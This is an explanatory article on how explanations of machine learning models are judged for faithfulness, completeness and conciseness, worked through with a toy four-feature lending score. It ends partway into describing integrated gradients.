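# Faithfulness, completeness and conciseness in explanations of machine learning models

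## Explanations of predictions and the properties asked of them

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to tell people why a model produced its output. A machine learning model is a program that turns an input into an output by steps that nobody wrote out. Its designers choose a general form with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure tunes these numbers until the model's outputs fit a large collection of examples. The trained model is then a mathematical function that takes an input and returns a prediction.

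"Prediction" here includes forecasts, diagnoses, risk scores, decisions to refuse a loan and the next word of a sentence. The pieces of information that make up the input are its features, such as an applicant's income and debts or the pixels of an X-ray. Researchers commonly write *f* for the model, *x* for the input and *f*(*x*) for the prediction.

Some models need much more explanation than others. Anyone who can add can understand a scorecard with four entries, but a deep neural network may have millions of parameters, and someone refused a loan would learn nothing from a printout of them all.

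### A lending model small enough to check by hand

Take an imaginary lender that computes a refusal score from four yes-or-no features:

score = 10 + 30 × (missed payment OR high debt) + 15 × (short credit history) + 5 × (low income)

Each bracket counts as 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The OR is inclusive and adds its points only once, so an applicant with both a missed payment and high debt gets the same 30 points as someone with only one. A score of 50 or more means refusal.

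One applicant has all four marks on file and scores 10 + 30 + 15 + 5 = 60, so the lender refuses. An applicant with none of them scores 10. This model is simple enough to build without machine learning, and real credit models are far larger, but the OR already makes its predictions awkward to explain, because either of the two facts it joins would add as many points alone as both do together.

### Why people want a prediction explained

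An applicant refused credit may want to know what to change, or whether to contest the decision. United States law also requires a creditor who turns someone down to send an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that those reasons have to reflect the real basis of the model's decision. They add that a false explanation could mislead a clinician who is checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and who may then rely on the model on the wrong grounds. It could also lead a developer who is trying to trace an error to a spurious feature to repair the wrong thing.

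Legal duty is a rare motive among the people who actually run these methods. When Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 59% said they had wanted to understand patterns in data, 59% to enhance trust and 53% to debug a model. Only 9% mentioned compliance with regulations. (The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been keener to reply.)

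Increasing trust is a somewhat questionable reason for explaining predictions, because a false explanation may increase trust as much as a true one. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, cites research finding that people tend to trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation.

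An explanation is true here if it correctly describes how the model made its prediction, whether or not it looks sensible. Suppose a model for reading chest X-rays has learned to rely on a hospital's label in the corner of the image. An explanation that cites the label is then correct, even though one that cites the lungs would look more reasonable. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) therefore separates an explanation's agreement with the model from its agreement with what people already believe. Of the papers it reviews from 2014 to 2020, a third evaluated explanations only with anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing.

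### Forms of explanation

Researchers have no agreed definition of an explanation, as Moshkovitz and colleagues complain. To start with, we can define it broadly as information given to a person about why a model produced an output, which is close to the definition that Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) use in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*. "Global" explanations describe a whole model, while "local" ones concern a single prediction. The refused applicant needs a local explanation.

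A *feature attribution* assigns each input feature a number representing its contribution to the output. For the refused applicant, it might assign 15 to the short credit history and 5 to the low income. It would have to split the remaining 30 somehow between the missed payment and the high debt. Attributions for images are usually heatmaps.

A *rationale* is a subset of the input given as the basis of the prediction, without numerical scores. Examples are "missed payment, short credit history" and a phrase highlighted in a film review as the reason a model judged the review negative. A common way to get a rationale is to compute attributions and keep the few features that score highest.

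A *simpler stand-in model*, or surrogate, imitates the original model, either everywhere or near one input, and explains it by being easy to read. For example, the rule "Refuse anyone with a short credit history" can stand in for the lending model. Four yes-or-no features give sixteen kinds of applicant, and the rule matches the lending model's decision on fourteen of them. It fails for the two kinds with a short history but no missed payment and no high debt.

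A *circuit* is a subset of a network's internal components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. If a neural network had learned the lending rule, its circuit for the 30 points might be a handful of units that switch on for a missed payment, for high debt or for both. Unlike attributions and rationales, a circuit is a claim about how the network computes its output from the input.

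*Written reasoning* is a language model's own account of how it reached an answer, written either on the way to the answer or afterwards. For the loan applicant, the model might write that a missed payment and a thin credit record make the loan too risky. The model may not have computed its answer that way. Dembinsky and colleagues do not count a template that only puts an attribution into words as this kind of explanation, because it adds nothing to the attribution's numbers.

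These forms can overlap. LIME, a 2016 method, fits a simple model to approximate the original near one input, then reports the simple model's weights as attributions. Other forms include the counterfactual, which describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different prediction.

### Soundness, completeness and conciseness

The same basic demands apply to all of these forms, and a distinction from formal logic helps to separate those demands. A deductive system is sound if every statement it can derive is true, and complete if it can derive every true statement. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) applies both terms to explanations. Soundness is how truthfully each component of an explanation describes the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is how much of that system the explanation describes ("the whole truth").

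Soundness and completeness come in degrees, and a designer can lower one without changing the other. Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender for a user study. They lowered the soundness of its explanations by showing a single one-feature decision tree instead of the hundred trees the system used, and lowered completeness by showing a listener only five of the fifteen similar users behind a recommendation.

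Explanations of the lending model can fail in the same two ways. Telling the refused applicant "your short credit history added 15 points" is truthful but omits the other 35 of the 50 added points. Another explanation might give a starting score of 10, with 15 points added for each of a missed payment, high debt and a short history, and 5 for low income. This mentions every feature and gives the correct total of 60, but it describes the model incorrectly. Someone with the same record but without the high debt would calculate a score of 45 and expect a loan, whereas the model also gives that person 60 and the lender refuses.

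What Kulesza and colleagues call soundness is, near enough, what most researchers now call faithfulness: how accurately an explanation represents what the model does.

An explanation that only had to be true and complete would be easy to give. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) points out that a neural network can always be explained completely by revealing all of its mathematical operations and parameters. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) adds that an explanation with perfect fidelity and completeness would equal the original model, and that if people could follow it, the model would not be a black box.

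The third demand is conciseness, which concerns how little a reader must take in. Nauta and colleagues base it on the limits of human cognition, and they add a warning from earlier work, "don't overwhelm", to their own call for completeness. Subhash and colleagues would rather define conciseness by the reader's effort than by length, but they concede that the definitions a computer can evaluate are all based on some notion of size.

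How much each property matters depends on the reader. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The applicant will act on whatever the explanation lists, so a wrong item is harmful. The applicant's explanation should therefore be short and give up some completeness before soundness. The scientist has time for a long explanation and the expertise to rule out false leads, but may miss a discovery if something is left out, so the scientist's explanation can give up some soundness before completeness.

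### An unsettled vocabulary

The literature does not use these words, or any others, in a uniform way. Nauta and colleagues distilled twelve properties of a good explanation, all with names beginning in "co". Six concern content:

- correctness, which is faithfulness to the model
- completeness
- consistency
- continuity, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations
- contrastivity, or whether the explanation says why this outcome occurred and not another
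- covariate complexity, or how understandable the features and their interactions are

Compactness, composition (the format) and confidence (whether the explanation includes a measure of certainty) concern presentation. The last group, context, coherence and controllability, concerns the user.

Subhash and colleagues reviewed the mathematical definitions instead and found that almost all of them fell into four groups: robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity. Faithfulness and complexity are described above. Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Homogeneity is whether an explanation's quality, in practice its faithfulness, is the same across subgroups such as women and men.

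Merging duplicates only partly explains the drop from twelve properties to four. Subhash and colleagues counted only properties that have a formula, which leaves little room for context or controllability. They also reject plausibility as a desirable property, since an explanation that exposes an implausible model has succeeded. Homogeneity is an addition, because Nauta and colleagues had put fairness out of scope. Completeness has no group of its own, and tests of whether an explanation omits something important fall under faithfulness.

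Other reviews arrive at other totals. Dembinsky and colleagues derive seven properties and sort the metrics from 362 publications under them, while *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) works with a framework of thirty. Much of the difference is in names, as four of the properties show:

| Property | Kulesza and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
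|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | soundness | correctness | faithfulness, fidelity | fidelity |
| Completeness | completeness | completeness | no separate group | no separate property |
| Conciseness | not defined | compactness | complexity, compactness | parsimony |
| Stability across similar inputs | not defined | continuity | robustness, sensitivity | continuity |

(Dembinsky and colleagues do list a property called coverage, but it asks only whether a method yields an explanation for every prediction.)

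Using one name for several properties does more harm than using several names for one, and "completeness" is the worst case. For Kulesza and colleagues, it means how much of the system an explanation describes. *Explaining Explanations* defines it as describing the system's operation accurately, which is nearly what everyone else calls faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues note that some of the literature treats the two words as synonyms. Subhash and colleagues found two more meanings among the formulas. In some papers, attributions are complete when they exactly match the change in the model's output. In another, completeness measures whether a set of human-readable concepts is enough to recover the model's predictions.

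Moshkovitz and colleagues instead judge completeness by whether an explanation covers enough for its intended use. Their example is a heatmap that correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram. The radiologist had already found the lesion, and the heatmap adds nothing about risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next.

The false account of the lending model, with its 15, 15, 15 and 5 points, shows how much these meanings differ. The four numbers add up to 50, the gap between the applicant's score of 60 and the score of 10 for someone with none of the marks. The account is therefore complete by the adding-up standard, called *additive completeness* from here on. It is incomplete by the standard of Kulesza and colleagues because it leaves out the OR, and by that of *Explaining Explanations* because it describes the model's operation wrongly.

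"Consistency" is similarly ambiguous. Nauta and colleagues use it for the requirement that identical inputs get identical explanations. In *Properties of Explanations*, a chapter of an online textbook, it means agreement between the explanations of different models that were trained on the same task and make similar predictions. When a paper reports consistent explanations, readers therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether the researchers ran one method twice on one model or compared two models.

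Researchers could avoid much of this by defining their terms, but few do. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve, while 56% claimed to have evaluated faithfulness. Among the practitioners in their study, 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

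### What the lender could leave out

The lender can give a clearly true and complete explanation of the lending model's decision by stating the applicant's four facts and the whole rule, including the threshold of 50. This explanation fits in a few lines only because the model is tiny.

Low income seems to be the first factor to drop from the explanation, because it only moved the score from 55 to 60 and the lender would have refused at 55 anyway. This works if the applicant is asking about the refusal, but an explanation of why the score is 60 needs those five points. It also seems possible to drop either the missed payment or the high debt, but not both. Either one triggers the same 30 points, so the score stays at 60 without the other. If both are dropped, the explanation no longer accounts for the refusal, because an applicant with only a short credit history and a low income scores 30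 and gets the loan.

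## Faithfulness and the tests for it

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people without being faithful to the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is, and argues that researchers should evaluate it separately from faithfulness. One of its examples is a program that learns from explanations people wrote and then produces a similar text for each of a model's predictions. The texts will probably read well because the program learned to imitate people, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's computation.

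They worry mainly about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it and may base a decision on reasons the model never used.

An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the right predictions more often and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its predictions. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats usefulness as a property separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

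In practice too, a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven collections of texts in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. In one collection, of reports on clinical trials, the model has to say whether a treatment had an effect. The researchers scored the words in two ways: by the model's attention weights, which set how much each word counts in later processing, and by gradients, which measure how far the output would move if an input changed slightly. Attention matched the human markings far better (0.506 against 0.016, where 1 is perfect agreement). But removing the words with the most attention affected the model's confidence no more than removing random words did, while removing the words with the largest gradients lowered it by 0.046. The effect is small and the model did the task badly,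 but the result is enough to show that agreement with people is poor evidence of faithfulness.

### Why there is no answer key

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot supply a correct explanation to compare others against, because if they understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they would not need one. Passages that people mark as evidence for a prediction only show what a person would rely on. They are especially unhelpful when the model is wrong, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may have to cite a bad reason.

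Researchers can sometimes get around this by planting the answer in the model. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to a chosen group. If the espresso is in that group, a correct heatmap has to highlight it and ignore the baboon. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) instead plants a backdoor, a trigger that changes the model's output whenever it appears in the image. Such tests are about as close to an answer key as anyone has come. But they cover only planted behaviour, and a method that finds a conspicuous trigger may still fail on the scattered evidence that models ordinarily use.

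Even when we know everything about a model, we don't always have a correct explanation to check others against. We know the lending model's whole rule, but whether the missed payment contributed 30 points, 15 points or none depends on what "contributed" means. We have to choose a meaning before any test of faithfulness can produce a number.

### Keeping or removing the stated reasons

Most tests change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation would lead one to expect. DeYoung and colleagues define two such tests for rationales. Write *s*(*x*) for the model's score in favour of the output it gave, which for a classifier is usually the probability of the predicted class, and *R* for the rationale. Then:

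sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

Sufficiency measures the gap between the model's original output and its output from the stated reasons alone, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when those reasons are removed, so a high value is good.

To apply these tests to the lending model, we need a baseline, which is a set of reference values that stand for a feature being absent. The natural choice is an applicant with none of the four marks, so "removing" a missed payment means switching that mark off. The refused applicant scores 60, and the possible two-reason rationales do as follows:

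| Rationale | Score if only these are kept | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Score if these are removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missed payment, short history | 55 | 5 | 45 | 15 |
| missed payment, high debt | 40 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| missed payment, low income | 45 | 15 | 55 | 5 |
| short history, low income | 30 | 30 | 40 | 20 |

(High debt can replace the missed payment in the first and third rows without changing any number.)

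Missed payment and short history do best on sufficiency. Someone with only those two marks scores 55, and the lender refuses. Missed payment and high debt do worse, with a gap of 20, because high debt adds nothing when there is already a missed payment. The order is reversed on comprehensiveness. Removing the missed payment and the high debt lowers the score by 30. Removing the missed payment and the short history lowers it by only 15, because the high debt still triggers the 30 points.

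The OR causes this. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests which erase parts of the input rely on the assumption that those parts contribute independently of one another. If the lender's score were a plain sum, the sufficiency gap and the comprehensiveness drop would always add up to 50, the whole difference between this applicant and the baseline. The rationale with the smallest gap would then always have the largest drop, so the two tests could never disagree. For missed payment and short history, they add up to only 20, because each calculation includes one of the two facts joined by the OR.

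Both tests catch omissions, although they catch different ones. A large sufficiency gap means that the rationale leaves out something the score needs. A small comprehensiveness drop may mean that it leaves out a substitute, which is what the high debt is here. (It may also mean that the stated reasons never mattered.)

Neither test is good at catching false inclusions. If the lender's form also recorded the applicant's favourite colour and the model ignored it, adding the colour to a rationale would not change either score. A rationale that lists the whole input gets a perfect score on both tests, with a gap of 0 and a drop of 50. This is a problem for loan applicants, the readers Subhash and colleagues think a wrong item harms most.

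DeYoung and colleagues partly deal with this by controlling length. They give every method the same number of words, equal to the average length of the passages people marked, or average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. A useless word then worsens the score by taking a place that a useful one could have had, but the score doesn't show which word was useless.

The two tests rank methods differently on real data as well. On film reviews, gradients did better than attention on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097). The differences are small, and LIME did better than both methods on both tests. DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

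### Testing the numbers in an attribution

An attribution gives amounts, so it allows a stricter test: do the amounts match what happens when features are absent? Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, pick random sets of features, all of the same size, and set each one to the baseline. They then correlate the resulting fall in the output with the total attribution of the set:

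faithfulness = corr over *S* of ( Σ φᵢ for *i* in *S* , *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *S* at baseline) )

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature *i*, and *S* is the set. A result of 1 means the attributions rise and fall exactly in step with the effects. Measures of this kind are still in use. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) includes one that runs from −1 to 1.

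The choice of set size matters a great deal. Here are two attributions for the refused applicant, with the features in the order missed payment, high debt, short history, low income. The "even split" is 15, 15, 15, 5. The "one at a time" attribution credits each feature with the fall in the score when that feature alone is absent, which gives 0, 0, 15, 5. The missed payment and the high debt get nothing because either one is enough to keep the score from falling when the other is absent.

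For the same model, applicant and baseline, the correlations depend on whether the test removes features singly or in pairs. When it removes single features, the correlation is 1 for the one-at-a-time attribution and 0 for the even split. When it removes pairs, the correlation is 0 for the one-at-a-time attribution and 0.58 for the even split.

The baseline is also a choice. Bhatt and colleagues mention several candidates, including an input for which the output is close to zero and the average of the training data. A lender who compared the applicant with the average applicant instead of a spotless one would get different effects for every feature.

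Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error and allow any kind of change to the input:

infidelity = E over *I* of [ *I*·φ − ( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*) ) ]²

*I* is the change, which the researcher draws at random from a chosen distribution, and E is the average over the draws. *I*·φ is the fall in output that the attributions predict. For yes-or-no features, it is the sum of the attributions of the marks that go from 1 to 0. An infidelity of zero is perfect. Doubling every attribution would leave a correlation unchanged but usually make the infidelity worse, so infidelity also tests whether the attributions are the right size.

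In the lending model, switching off one mark at a time gives the one-at-a-time attribution an infidelity of 0 by construction. The even split is wrong by 15 for two of the four marks, which gives an average squared error of 112.5. Switching off all four marks at once lowers the score by 50. The even split predicts exactly 50 and has an infidelity of 0, while the one-at-a-time attribution predicts 20 and has an infidelity of 900. Any attribution that adds up to 50 also has an infidelity of 0 on this version of the test, including one that assigns the whole 50 to the low income.

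Yeh and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage. They prove that several existing attribution methods each give the best possible explanation for some choice of changes. Gradients are best when the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time. When the changes remove single features, the best method is occlusion, which records the effect of each removal. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added, are best for a particular distribution over sets of features. Researchers therefore cannot use infidelity to determine which of these methods is most faithful until someone has decided which changes matter. A researcher could also, deliberately or not, pick the changes that suit a favourite method.

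Infidelity and the correlation test can each catch both false inclusions and omissions. The predicted fall is too big when a feature has a large attribution but no effect, and too small when a feature has an effect but no attribution. But a test that removes single features will count the missed payment's 15 points as a false inclusion, even though the model does use missed payments.

Attributions can also reflect the size of a feature's effect but not its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports on attributions for 116 features extracted from a network's internal activity. With a linear classifier, attributions from SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, correlated moderately with the size of the effect of artificially changing each feature (0.256). Their correlation with the direction of the effect was indistinguishable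 from zero (−0.054). These attributions could be of some use for finding which features matter, but not for working out whether a feature pushes the output up or down.

### Tests that reverse each other's rankings

Shanklin and colleagues define this kind of disagreement precisely. They call two tests "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some model and input, the tests rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders of faithfulness. The lending model already shows that sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity is also rank-non-equivalent to each of them.

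Their proof uses a model with four yes-or-no features whose score is 20 when all four are on. Infidelity switches off single features, and the rationale for the other two tests consists of the two features with the highest attributions. They compare three attributions:

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
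| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions does best on exactly one test. The model isn't especially strange, since switching a feature on never lowers its score.

One example is enough for a proof of this kind, but it doesn't show how often the tests disagree in practice. Earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues on heatmaps for images provides evidence on that. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises their findings: several popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly, and the method that ranks highest on one often ranks lowest on another.

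To locate the source of the disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues break every test into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the researcher runs the model. The assessment is what counts as a good result for a single comparison. The aggregation is the rule for combining the results into one number. They fit eight existing tests into this scheme, including the four above:

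| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | the input after each of many changes | squared error of the predicted fall, with the sign reversed | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | the input with random feature sets of one size at baseline | the fall, paired with the total attribution | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the rationale | how far the score falls | average (of a single comparison) |
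| Sufficiency | the rationale alone | how well the score holds up | average (of a single comparison) |

The breakdown makes some similar tests easy to spot. For example, the "area over the perturbation curve", a common test for heatmaps, has the same assessment and aggregation as comprehensiveness. It differs only in that it removes the top-ranked regions in several steps and averages over the steps.

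### Inputs unlike the training data

All of these tests depend on removing parts of an input, which is harder than it sounds for most models. Switching off a mark in the lending model gives another possible applicant, but blacking out a patch of a photograph or deleting words from a sentence creates an input that rarely occurs in the training data. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may then change because the input is strange, not because the missing part was important.

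Removing too little can be just as misleading. Yeh and colleagues observe that deleting random scattered pixels loses hardly any information because the neighbouring pixels remain, so they remove whole squares instead.

A well-known remedy is to retrain the model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

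1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image.
2. Remove the highest-ranking pixels, say the top 10%, from the whole dataset.
3. Train a new model on the damaged images and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger fractions.

If accuracy drops sharply, the pixels that the method ranked highest carried information. The new model was trained on damaged images, so unfamiliarity with the damage does not explain the drop.

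Retraining takes a lot of computation because each attribution method needs new models for each fraction, and Hooker and colleagues trained five times for each combination. *GANMEX* (2020) also notes that the procedure measures a series of new models, so its results depend more on which features are informative in the dataset than on the model someone wanted to explain.

Suppose the lender's model had been trained on data in which most people with a missed payment also had high debt. If we deleted missed payments from all the files and trained again, the new model could rely on debt and might be nearly as accurate, even though the original model used missed payments. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. This makes it hard to interpret a result in which accuracy doesn't fall. In the experiments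 of *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, removing the pixels that three attribution methods ranked highest did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. The methods may have ranked the wrong pixels highest, or the remaining pixels may have contained the same information.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong et al., 2022) describes a subtler problem called class information leakage. If a method accurately marks the pixels of a bird and we black them out, the blacked-out region is shaped like a bird, and a retrained model can learn to recognise that shape. Accuracy then stays high, so the method scores badly even though it marked the right pixels. The paper shows that the shape of the mask alone can badly distort the results.

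Their own procedure, ROAD, fills the gaps with estimates from the surrounding pixels plus some noise, which makes the mask's outline hard to detect. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this as effectively removing the information about the mask. Leakage is still a concern, though, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a ROAD evaluation to the standard deletion tests for this reason.

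### Randomising the model

Other checks change the model instead of the input. If shuffling the point values in the lending model doesn't change an explanation method's output, the method can hardly be describing those values. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests for heatmaps, which the paper calls saliency maps.

The parameter test compares a trained network's heatmaps before and after its parameters are replaced with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output end. The label test trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should look very different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

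Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights the regions that matter to a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps barely changed even when all the parameters were random, and they looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using any model. People had liked these heatmaps because they were crisp and showed recognisable objects.

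These results were influential, but later work has made them look less decisive. Yona and Greenfeld argue that the choice of images confounded the comparison. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so heatmaps for a trained network and a random one could both reasonably highlight it. We could then learn nothing about the method from their resemblance. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks, such as the espresso and the baboon, in which the right heatmap differs from the one an untrained network would produce. Guided backpropagation passed these tests, as did plain gradients. They still accept that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they worry that this requirement, when applied carefully, may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

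Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in the parameter test. One is that a method does well when its heatmaps before and after randomisation are dissimilar, even if they are only noise. Any two samples of random noise are dissimilar, so a method that returned pure noise would get close to the best possible score. Gradients in common types of network are rather noisy, which may be part of why they did so well on the test.

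The other fault is that randomising from the output end leaves the early layers intact at first. If those layers filter out a patch of lake in the background, no later layer can respond to the lake, whether or not that layer's parameters are random. A faithful heatmap should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation, but the test penalises it for doing so.

Binder and colleagues also compared the results with a removal test that replaced patches of each image with a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation check badly, clearly beat plain gradients on this test. This means the randomisation check is a poor basis for rejecting or endorsing a method. It doesn't establish that guided backpropagation is faithful, because blurred patches can also produce unnatural inputs.

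### Incomplete definition or bad measurement

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why the tests disagree so much: researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might share one idea that is too incomplete to determine a test, or they might be measuring the same quantity with different amounts of error. Shanklin and colleagues think the second reason best explains the tests they examined. For example, it is unclear whether the rationale "missed payment, short history" means that those facts were enough for a refusal or that the refusal depended on them, and we cannot check its accuracy until we know which is meant. Jacovi and Goldberg had themselves called the requirement "vague and incomplete" in a later paper.

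The lending model supports this view, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree even though the model involves no noise, strange input or retraining. Both sets of numbers are correct. Missed payment and short history is a good answer if the lender means "these two facts alone would have led us to refuse you", but missed payment and high debt is the right one if the lender means "without these two facts your score would have fallen the furthest".

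Other researchers blame the measurements. Shanklin and colleagues quote one group that concluded some of these tests "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Tomsett and colleagues found that certain scores depend heavily on technical settings that the tests' inventors had not documented. Leakage through the mask and the excellent scores of random noise are also failures of measurement.

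Part of Shanklin and colleagues' case against this diagnosis is weak. They argue that because their scheme reproduces each test exactly, the tests must differ in what they define, not in how well they measure it. But any formula exactly measures the quantity it defines, even if that quantity is useless. Their scheme also admits only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. This excludes ROAR and the randomisation checks, as well as the view that faithfulness is about a network's internal steps, which people who study circuits usually care about. They restrict their conclusion to tests within this scope, and they concede that some choices, such as the baseline, could count as either specification or measurement.

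I expect each diagnosis to be right about some disagreements. A fairly simple way to tell which one applies is to consider whether anyone could want to know what causes the disagreement. An applicant could reasonably care whether the stated reasons were enough for the refusal, or whether removing them would have changed it. They could also care whether they are being compared with someone who has a spotless record or someone who only just qualified, a choice that Shanklin and colleagues examine for credit notices. But nobody wants an explanation's score to depend on the outline of a hole in a photograph, and a test needs repair when a difference of that kind causes the disagreement.

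Perfect faithfulness is not a realistic target under either diagnosis. Jacovi and Goldberg expect nearly every method to fail on some input, because an explanation loses information by simplifying the model. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or range of inputs than keep publishing counterexamples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several different tests and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible as long as nobody averages the results into a single grade. If the lender claims only that a missed payment and a short history were enough for a refusal, the low comprehensiveness score of 15 does not count against the explanation.

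## Completeness as contributions that add up

Removing the refused applicant's marks one at a time lowers the score by 0, 0, 15 and 5 points. These drops add up to 20, but the applicant scores 50 points more than someone with no marks, so the other 30 points are unexplained.

Additive completeness rules out such a gap. It requires the attributions φᵢ to satisfy

Σ φᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

where *x* is the input and *x*′ is the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this property simply "completeness" and treat it as a sanity check on a method's accounting. They think it is clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, for example to set an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label.

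### Why the single removals fall short

Write M for a missed payment and D for high debt, each 1 or 0. The OR then equals M + D − MD, so the score is

10 + 30 × (M + D − MD) + 15 × (short credit history) + 5 × (low income)

The product MD equals 1 only when both causes are present, and subtracting it keeps the model from adding the 30 points twice. If we remove only the missed payment, M and MD both fall from 1 to 0, and the two changes cancel. The same happens if we remove only the debt, so neither removal takes away any of the 30 points.

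Overlap can also make the total too large. If the lender added the 30 points only when an applicant had both a missed payment and high debt, removing either one would lower the score by 30. The drops from the four single removals would then add up to 80 points, although there are only 50 to explain.

A model that is a plain sum of one term per feature has no product terms, so the effects of removing each feature on its own always add up to the effect of removing them all. Any other model requires a rule for dividing the joint effects of several features among them, and complete attribution methods differ mainly in that rule.

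### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a shared cost among the players who incurred it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, spell out the analogy: the features are the players and the model's output is the cost. Let *N* be the set of all features, and let *v*(*S*) be the output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. Then

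φᵢ = Σ over *S* ⊆ *N* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (|*N*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*N*|! ] × ( *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) )

The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*. If we start from the baseline and switch the features to the applicant's values one by one, the formula gives the change in the score from switching feature *i*, averaged over all orders.

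Four features can be ordered in 24 ways. In 12 of these orders, the missed payment comes before the high debt and raises the score by 30 points. In the other 12, the debt has already raised the score by those 30 points, so the missed payment adds nothing. The missed payment's average contribution is therefore 15 points, and so is the debt's. The short history adds 15 points and the low income adds 5 in every order.

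The resulting contributions are 15, 15, 15 and 5. They must sum to 50 because the score rises from 10 to 60 in each of the 24 orders, so the average rise is 50.

However, the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a 100-by-100-pixel image, which has 10,000 features and 10,000! orders. Practical tools therefore approximate the values or use the structure of a particular kind of model.

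### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method that avoids the orders by moving all the features at once. It works as follows:

1. Choose a baseline *x*′, such as a black image.
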